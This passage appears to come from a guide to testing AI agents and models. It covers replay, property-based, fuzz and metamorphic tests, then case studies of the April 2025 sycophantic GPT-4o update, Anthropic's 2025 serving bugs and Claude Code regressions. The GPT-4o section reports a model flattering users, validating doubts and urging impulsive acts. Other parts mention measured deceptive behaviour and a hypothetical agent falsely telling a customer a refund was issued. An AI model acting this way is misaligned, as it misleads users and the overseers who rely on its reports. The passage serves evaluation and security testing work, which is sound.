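If `agent[2]` also comes from the record, the replay ends with an email promising a refund that the tool has just refused. The model wrote that email after a successful payment, so checking it would not show how the model responds to a refusal. The check on the tool is still valid.

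The team could run `agent[2]` live instead. Chawla and Koul's tests do this without any drawback because their model is simulated. A real model might apologise, try again with $80 or pass the complaint to a colleague, and might do something different on the next run. The test would then need repeated trials, like any other eval. Replay is exact only up to the first result that differs from the record.

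Chronicle detects some of these departures. If the model now looks up the order first and the record contains no lookup, the replay stops with an error and the team has to record the case again. However, the check only counts how often the run crosses each boundary, so an agent that now emails the customer before issuing the refund, rather than afterwards, still passes. Any call the programmer forgot to mark also runs live and is not checked.

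Changing the model or prompt is a bigger problem. If the shop switches to a new model, the replay test will still pass, because `agent[1]` returns what the old model wrote. The test can't show whether the new model would confuse the two numbers or make a mistake the old one never made. To find out, the team has to give the old conversation to the new model, and its answer is only one sample of what it might write. The replay test is still worth keeping, because the tool should refuse an excessive refund whichever model requests it.

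### Unit tests of the tools

Ordinary unit tests also work as well as ever on an agent's tools. They usually replace outside services with mocks, which return whatever the programmer specifies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples for a web search tool. One test has the mock return a page and checks that the page appears in the result. Another simulates a lost connection and checks that the tool reports the error.

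A test of the refund tool could make a mock payment service time out, then check that the tool returns "payment failed" rather than "refund complete". The test would miss an agent that receives "payment failed" and still tells the customer that her money is on its way.

Testing each tool alone also misses faults that depend on several tools. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) found 365 security faults in 20 popular agent applications, and about 83% of them required more than one tool to trigger.

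### Rules for every input

Property-based testing replaces the single recorded input with many generated ones. As Maaz and DeVoe (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, describe it, the programmer specifies the range of inputs and a property that must always hold, and the software tries random inputs from that range. The refund tool should never pay more than the order was worth:

```python
@given(price=integers(0, 2000), amount=integers(0, 2000))
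def test_refund_never_exceeds_price(price, amount):
    shop = TestShop(order_id=4821, price=price)
    issue_refund(shop, order_id=4821, amount=amount)
    assert shop.total_refunded(4821) <= price
```

This test would probably find the problem with the flat cap. If the software draws prices and amounts evenly from the range, about 3% of pairs have an amount under the $500 cap but above the price. A run of 100 random pairs therefore has about a 96% chance of including at least one such pair.

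The test makes only one request per order, so it would miss a tool that pays the same refund twice. A team can also check the shop's records against the rule after every trial of the whole agent, which would catch a second payment if one occurred. This check needs no model to judge the result and doesn't depend on how the agent worded its emails.

Someone still has to think of the properties. Maaz and DeVoe had an agent infer them from the code and documentation of Python packages and then write the tests. Manual review found that 56% of the agent's bug reports were valid, so a programmer would need to check its suggestions.

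Fuzz testing also generates large numbers of inputs, many of them deliberately strange, and traditionally looks for crashes, but a tool can do something wrong without crashing. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, therefore derived security rules from the descriptions that tools provide to models. For example, if a tool's description limits it to files in one folder, it should never open one elsewhere. They tested 3,405 tools from 273 servers that supply tools to agents, and found 253 verified bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 of the servers. A language model helped match the rules to the tools, but it did not decide whether a tool had broken one.

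*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) included the agent in the test. Its software looks for inputs that crash a tool, has a language model write a plausible user request containing such an input, and gives the request to an agent. In one example, a map tool rejects searches of 100 characters or more, but the description the agent sees doesn't mention the limit, so a request with a long list of addresses makes the agent's call fail. The method found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests, while asking a language model to invent requests from the tools' documentation found 38 with 28,824.

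### Comparing related requests

When nobody has written down the correct answer, a team can use metamorphic testing, which compares results on related inputs. Suppose two tests contain the same complaint about a kettle, but one gives the delivery date as 3 March and the other as "last Tuesday", which was the same day. The agent should issue the same refund in both. The test would also pass if the agent wrongly refunded a toaster both times, because it only checks that the results match.

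*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied this idea to agents with tools, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Code checked whether the final state of the environment met the task's requirements, so agents could take different steps and still pass. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests. When Gupta paraphrased the requests, reordered them, and added irrelevant details and corrections, the agents succeeded in 141 of 160 runs (88.1%). Current models may well do better, and 20 tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere.

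With a live model, the comparison is no longer exact, because two runs can have different results even if the wording makes no difference. A team has to compare success rates over many runs, and it should rerun the original wording to see how much the results vary from run to run.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, included such reruns when they reworded 19 science and mathematics problems for seven models without tools. The steadiest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases. Yet its solutions resembled the reference solutions less than those of the larger Qwen model, which was less steady. The scores measure similarity of text rather than correctness, but they illustrate that a model can be consistent without being especially good.

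False alarms take up a lot of time. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes 561,297 tests of three language models on language tasks. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), by the same group, the models failed 18% of the tests on average, but only about 62% of the 937 failures the researchers checked by hand were real.

Milev and colleagues had a similar problem with false alarms when they used reworded requests to find wrong answers from agents. They flagged a request only if the agent's tool calls and the tool's results both differed between wordings and a language model judged the answer implausible. Of 1,156 flagged requests, 622 were real failures and 534 (46%) were false alarms. They call this a low false-positive rate, but it is low only compared with the two simpler methods they tried, where more than 90% of the alarms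 were false.

The real failures could still be useful. One agent, asked for cancer research from 2020, returned an article from 2024 because the search tool's description didn't explain how to specify a date. After Milev and colleagues corrected the description, the agent found an article from 2020.

Similar requests can also require different results, as with returns on day 30 and day 31 under a 30-day limit. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated tests for both sides of such limits by talking to a customer-service agent and extracting the rules it stated. They then inserted faults into the policies of two agents to see whether the tests would work as regression tests. The tests detected all eight faults in an airline agent but only four of eight in a retail agent. An earlier method detected five of the airline faults and two of the retail faults, using fewer than a third as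 many tests.

A language model judges the results, so these tests are less exact than a check on a refund record. They also depend on the agent mostly following its policy when the team generates them. If the refund agent already wrongly tells every customer they have 60 days to return a kettle, the method may produce a test that requires a refund on day 45.

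## How the GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o was a chat model with a memory of past conversations, not a full agent. The case is still useful because OpenAI afterwards described its release checks in more detail than companies usually give.

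According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

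### How the update made the model sycophantic

AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge their answers, instead of giving better answers. When one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

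The sycophancy came from the update's training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, software rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Other changes involved memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

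OpenAI does not say how much weight each change carried, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the old training favoured a frank answer over a flattering one by 10 points, and each of three changes reduced that lead by 4. The frank answer would still lead by 6 points after any one change and by 2 after any two, but it would trail by 2 after all three. A test that checked each change separately and recorded only which answer the model gave would find nothing wrong.

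OpenAI tests many adjustments separately, combines them, and evaluates the combined model before launch. It did this for the April 2025 update, but had no test for sycophancy. The cause of a failure is also harder to find when several changes are released together. Five changes allow 32 combinations, and comparing them all could mean training 32 models.

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a simpler explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to a single cause, too much weight on conversations that users had liked. Neither account mentions an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much their combination mattered.

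### What the checks reported

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evals | Fixed datasets on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| Safety evals | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough for a test with users |
| Expert testing | Conversations between experienced staff and the model, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
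| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evals covered personality but missed a large change in it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded personality, but a grader that rewards warmth, for example, would give a flattering answer a high score. Memory makes this testing harder. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that ChatGPT behaves differently depending on what it has stored about a user, so OpenAI would need simulated users with different histories and could never cover every history.

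OpenAI gives no separate safety results for the update, but it runs A/B tests only after its safety checks, so the update probably passed them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the update came from a handful of candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The safety evals mostly tested whether the model refused harmful requests. Asking for an opinion on a business plan is a harmless request, and the damage comes from the model's agreement. The update could therefore pass nearly all of these tests without gaming them and still be sycophantic.

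### When users like the fault

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH as the April update.

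The A/B test tried the update on real users' own questions, which is normally a good defence against evals that don't match real use. It missed the flattery because the users also acted as graders, and they liked it. Suppose people prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time. In 100 comparisons, that result could easily be chance, but in 10,000 the standard error is half a percentage point, so 55% is ten standard errors above an even split. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. A slower staged rollout, judged by the same measures, would have had the same problem.

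The test also shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward and as a measure of whether the model had improved. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test even if its answers are no better.

People liked HH in the test, but users complained about it within hours. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", and most people may have gone on liking the update. Another possible reason is that OpenAI, according to its first statement, had focused on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it can miss that praise which is pleasant in one answer becomes irritating by the tenth.

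Some people were in danger because ChatGPT's responses didn't irritate them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they don't attribute these to the April update alone. Some users returned every day for many hours, so a company that measures success by how often people come back would count them as satisfied.

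### Why the testers lost the argument

OpenAI says it trusted good evals and A/B results over "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers that decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

OpenAI's release rules made this outcome more likely. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) notes that a bad result on a safety test could block a launch, but signals about the model's general behaviour and personality could not. Lambert adds that researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores and find it hard to trust a gut feeling over them. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. When almost all of them are good, it's easy to assume they cover everything important.

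Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before the launch, but the release process had no way to take their findings into account.

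Overruling a vague impression is sometimes reasonable. Lambert points out that odd models are common and that testers can struggle to say what is wrong with them. But OpenAI could have turned the impression into a test before deciding. For example, a metamorphic test could present the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The model's criticism should be equally harsh both times. A few hundred such pairs would give the testers a number to compare with the A/B results.

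### A known risk without a test

By OpenAI's own account, it had foreseen the risk of sycophancy but had no deployment eval that tracked it. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of its release process.

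Researchers outside OpenAI had studied sycophancy for years, so OpenAI could have built on published work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the warning about "sycophant models" to a researcher in 2021, and report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy eval in 2022. Lambert lists several earlier publications, including the well-known paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

It was harder to foresee how this particular failure would come about, and there is no sign that anyone predicted how these changes would combine. OpenAI also says that it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. That explanation is weaker, because OpenAI employees had debated similar dangers in 2020, when some customers of Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology, became emotionally dependent on their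 chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

A team can test for a fault without predicting its cause. A sycophancy eval would work the same way whether the sycophancy came from thumbs ratings, memory or both.

### Neglect or a limit of evaluation

In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI was negligent. Sycophancy was one of the most likely failures and not especially hard to test for, he writes, and OpenAI then ignored the experts who noticed it. He wants OpenAI to test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might get wrong, hold a large brainstorming session about other possible failures, and give expert testers something close to a veto. He also thinks OpenAI habitually tests for particular problems and never for worrying behaviour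 in general.

Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but also asks what those tests would have shown. This matters because a score doesn't stop a release unless somebody has decided how bad it must be to do so.

OpenAI restored the previous version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG. Chief executive Sam Altman considered that version too sycophantic as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A regression eval with GG as the baseline might have caught the jump to HH, but it would not have flagged the flattery already present in GG.

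Lambert blames the model's sycophancy on an error in training and evaluation, and says OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its evals. He rejects the theory, popular among some of his colleagues, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose to increase use. OpenAI concluded that "our evals won't catch everything", especially subtle changes in tone or style, and that real-world use helps it find problems.

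That is true in general, and Mowshowitz accepts it too, but it doesn't excuse this release. OpenAI needed to test for behaviour that its own rules discouraged and to investigate when its testers objected, neither of which required imagining a new kind of failure. Mowshowitz's remedies would help with both, although brainstorming can only produce tests for failures that a participant thinks of.

### What OpenAI changed

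OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evals to its release process and to let problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned fuller release notes and an optional early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would require larger changes in how companies develop and train models.

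OpenAI published the first results in August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model. An offline eval used fixed messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a sycophantic reply.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so a good result on a similar eval is weaker evidence than it seems. Measurements on real conversations are somewhat better evidence. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. The comparison used the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so it doesn't show whether the new eval would have caught the April update.

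These tests also made better use of A/B traffic by checking a random sample of responses for a known fault instead of measuring only what users liked. OpenAI later did the same for deception. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports deceptive behaviour by the "Thinking" version in 1.6% of pre-release A/B traffic.

The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

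The later system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant cover emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and responses to users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. They list no sycophancy score among their safety results, though OpenAI may still run that eval internally. The two dangers they cover are more serious than flattery but different from it, and a model that tells someone a soggy cereal café has potential would probably pass both tests.

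A decline on these evals doesn't necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced. A/B measurements also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence, because bad responses are rare and the tests are small. OpenAI released the model and continued to investigate.

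The tests have become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced simulated users, so that problems can develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of messages complying with the company's policy on emotional reliance fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. That is about seven times as many noncompliant messages, but OpenAI found the difference was not statistically significant. If messages were independent, a test would need about 310 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size. A real test would need more, because messages within one conversation tend to resemble each other.

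## How faults in serving Claude escaped testing in 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o was a newly trained version of the model, but a model's answers can also get worse without new training. Three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse in August and early September 2025, as the company explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights. To serve it, a company loads the weights onto many servers, and a load balancer sends each request to one of them. That server calculates token probabilities, and its sampling code uses them to choose each token of the answer. A mistake at any of these steps can make the answer worse even if the weights are correct. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs), and each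 needs its own optimised code.

Faults of this kind often produce no error message. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 reports of such "silent errors" in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving models. One error cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

| Fault | Began | Claude models affected | Anthropic's response |
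|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Began deploying a fix on 4 September |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back the change on 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

### Requests on the wrong servers

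Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of a million tokens. From 5 August, its routing software sent some ordinary, short requests to these servers, and the answers were worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why servers configured for long texts did worse on short ones.

At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

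About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users is so much larger than the share of requests because an agent sends a new request in every round of its loop, so one task can take dozens. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

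1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

However, the requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server answered a request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. Suppose a user's 50 requests belong to five conversations of ten, and the router chooses a server only once per conversation. The chance of being affected falls to 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 4%, but an affected user gets ten bad responses in a row. The share of misrouted requests is 0.8% either way. The 33% is therefore close to Anthropic's 30% only by coincidence, since the real figure also reflects how much each person used Claude Code and the days when far more than 0.8% of requests were misrouted.

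Sticky routing also helps explain why users gave conflicting reports. Some repeatedly got bad responses from Claude over an afternoon, while most of their colleagues noticed nothing.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API, which programmers use to access Claude. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

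In its first public notice on Opus 4.1, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic said that an update to the software that serves the model caused the problem from 25 to 28 August, which matches this fault. By Willison's count, it lasted 56.5 hours. He thought the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often prove unfounded, which also makes justified ones easy to dismiss.

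Ordinary software can check for Thai characters in an answer to an English question without judging the answer's quality. Anthropic has since added such a test to its deployment process. The test won't catch the syntax errors, because they consist of normal characters in the wrong places.

### The workaround that hid a bug

The fault that dropped the most probable token has a longer history. Claude's software draws each token from only the most probable candidates, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the tokens by probability, which is slow because each model is spread over tens of chips or more. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens and tolerates some errors among the least probable ones.

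In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which the software should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

Anthropic later traced the problem to a mismatch between number formats. The model calculates probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converts some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could use slightly different values. In a simplified example, one step might record the highest probability as 0.5013 while another has the same value rounded to 0.5. A filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5013 would then discard the most probable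 token.

In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause. They had fixed one cause of missing tokens, but approximate top-k was another. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The workaround had accidentally hidden this bug for months, so removing it let the bug reach users.

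A missing token does more harm when the model gave it a high probability. Suppose the refund agent has written "We will refund you $" and gives 80 a probability of 97%. If the software drops that token, it has to choose among alternatives that share the remaining 3%, and nearly all of them are wrong. In a friendly greeting, several words would do equally well, so nobody would notice that the most likely one was missing. The damage is therefore likely to be worst in numbers, names and code, where there is often only one right token.

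The bug was also hard to reproduce. Its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and found signs of it in Opus 3 only after users reported problems. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

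In *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. Anthropic's published test code for the compiler bug only prints its results, so a person has to read them. Hearn also noted that the company planned to rely even more on evals.

Hearn has a point, because this part of the system can be checked exactly. Approximate top-k must always include the most probable token in its results, and a slow, exact calculation can identify that token. A property-based test could check this rule on thousands of random inputs without generating any text. But a unit test of top-k alone might still have passed, since the bug depended on the surrounding operations. The check would have had to run inside the complete compiled program, on TPUs and at the batch sizes used in production. A regression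 test for the December failure could also have passed if it covered only temperature zero and one batch size.

Anthropic now uses exact top-k and runs more of the sampling code at 32 bits. During the investigation, its engineers found that exact top-k was no longer too slow to use, which largely removed the original reason for approximating it.

### Why average scores hardly changed

Before a deployment, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evals, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. Anthropic says its evals "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" and that it relied too heavily on noisy ones.

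The routing fault illustrates the problem. Suppose a misrouted request scores 10 points lower on some measure of quality. At 0.8% of requests, the average falls by

0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points

and at 16% it falls by

0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points

Both drops are smaller than the 2.2 to 6.0 points by which results varied when Bjarnason and colleagues repeated runs without changing anything. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time and trials are independent, detecting the smaller drop would take about 3.9 million trials per version, and detecting the larger one would take about 9,800.

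Anthropic could have found the same fault with far fewer trials by scoring each type of server separately. In this example, the success rate on the wrong servers is 70% instead of 80%, and detecting that difference takes about 290 trials per server type. The overall average is much less sensitive because it mixes a few bad responses with many good ones. However, a team would need to suspect that the type of server matters, or routinely break down its results by server, hardware and region.

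Claude's ability to recover from mistakes also hid them. When a serving fault puts a syntax error into a program, a coding agent may run the program, read the error message and correct the line. An eval that grades only the finished program records a success. If a fault causes a mistake in 20% of tasks and the agent repairs nine in ten of them, the success rate falls by only 2 points, although another 18% of tasks took longer because of repairs. Counting errors and repeated edits in the transcripts would help reveal these repairs. Recovering from one mistake is easier than recovering from ten in a row, so sticky routing could ruin a few users' work by repeatedly sending their requests to a faulty server, while Claude still scored well on an eval with isolated mistakes.

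An eval can only find faults in the system it runs on. If a team sends its test requests straight to a correctly configured server, the requests bypass the router, so running more trials won't reveal a routing fault. Anthropic ran evals regularly, but it did not run them continuously on the systems that served its users.

Customers face the same difficulty when several companies serve one model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some scored only 61 to 72% on a rough measure of how closely their tool calling matched a reference version's. A shop that tests its refund agent with one provider and deploys it with another has therefore tested a different system, even if the model's name is the same.

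### Canary releases and spot checks

A canary release, or small staged rollout, works well when a fault causes crashes, because the error rate jumps. Anthropic's servers kept responding normally, so the company needed a way to detect that the answers were worse.

User feedback is a weak signal of such faults. Suppose a canary group makes 10,000 requests, and users normally give 2% of answers a thumbs-down. A fault spoils 0.8% of the answers, and a quarter of those get a thumbs-down they would not otherwise have received. That adds 20 complaints to the usual 200, which already varies by about 14 by chance. Anthropic doesn't report what its canary groups showed, but it says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

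Spot checks are even less likely to find such a fault. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, an engineer who tries 20 prompts has an 85% chance of seeing no misrouted requests, assuming each prompt is routed independently. Follow-up prompts in the same conversation add little, because sticky routing sends most of them to the same server. If she does get a poor answer, she may reasonably attribute it to ordinary randomness.

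According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, by late August developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Its engineers knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. Three overlapping faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the deterioration looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, because it was routine.

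### Privacy as a limit on diagnosis

The quickest way to understand a bad answer is to read the whole conversation and run it again. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers can do this, especially if the user has not sent the conversation to the company as feedback. While these rules protected users, they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

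Loosening the rules would be a poor solution because people tell Claude about their health, their employers and their unpublished work. Some checks don't require anyone to read a conversation. For instance, software could count how often answers to English prompts contain Thai characters and report only the totals for each server. But someone has to choose what to count, so totals are little help in finding a symptom nobody expects.

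Engineers can read and rerun conversations that users submit. In the incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic says detailed reports from the community helped it isolate the bugs. But these submissions are a biased sample, because users are more likely to report a Chinese word in the middle of a sentence than a slightly worse plan for reorganising a program.

### What Anthropic changed, and what happened next

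Anthropic promised to run quality evals continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It also developed evals that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

Researchers have published several methods for that last task. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, compare each token from a server with the token that a trusted copy of the model chooses using the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens normally match, so errors stand out. In one test, they introduced a bug that made the sampling code choose 1% of tokens with equal probability from the 2 or 32 most likely options. The method found both versions of the bug in Llama 3.1 8B. In the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic method could not distinguish the top-2 version from harmless differences between types of hardware,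 but a variant that weighted rare, large deviations more heavily could.

Customers can also monitor a model through its API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and tests whether the average log probabilities have changed. It costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods and can detect a single step of further training. However, it needs an API that returns log probabilities, and it could miss a fault like the top-k bug, in which the model calculates the right probabilities but the software then picks a token from the wrong list.

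After detecting a fault, a team still has to find its cause. The tool built by Gu and colleagues compares the internal calculations of a faulty serving program with those of a trusted one. In a benchmark of 17 real errors, it ranked the faulty component among the three most likely causes 80% of the time on the first attempt, at about $30 per diagnosis. However, it works only on errors that recur reliably and lie in the model's own calculations. It would not have helped with the routing fault and might well have had trouble with the top-k bug.

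Anthropic seems to have become faster at fixing faults since 2025, though the evidence is thin. In April 2026, a fault reduced the quality of some structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed format that other software can read. It lasted just under ten hours, according to *Incident History*, a copy of the company's status log. The routing fault of 2025 had lasted a month before Anthropic began to deploy a fix. But broken formatting is easier to notice than slightly worse reasoning, and the log doesn't show whether an eval or a customer found the 2026 fault.

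Configuration errors between servers also continued into 2026. In *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), Anthropic attributes about two hours of failures that January to a mismatch that overloaded some of its servers. The fault produced visible errors, so it was much easier to find than the misrouted requests of August 2025.

When users complained about Claude Code in the spring of 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out its API and the servers behind it, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This was an improvement on August 2025, when its engineers could not tell which part of the system was at fault. But neither its evals nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the complaints at first, because the faults this time were in the product built around the model.

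## How Claude Code got worse in 2026 while its tests passed

Claude Code is a harness, so Anthropic can change how the agent behaves without changing the model. In March and April 2026, three such changes made Claude Code worse at programming. They also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic reversed the last of the changes on 20 April and explained all three on 23 April.

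| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Claude models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a vague, general decline, much as they had in 2025. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

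### A loss the evals had measured

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts. More thinking usually gives better results but takes more time and tokens. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high, and some users complained that Claude occasionally thought so long that the program seemed frozen.

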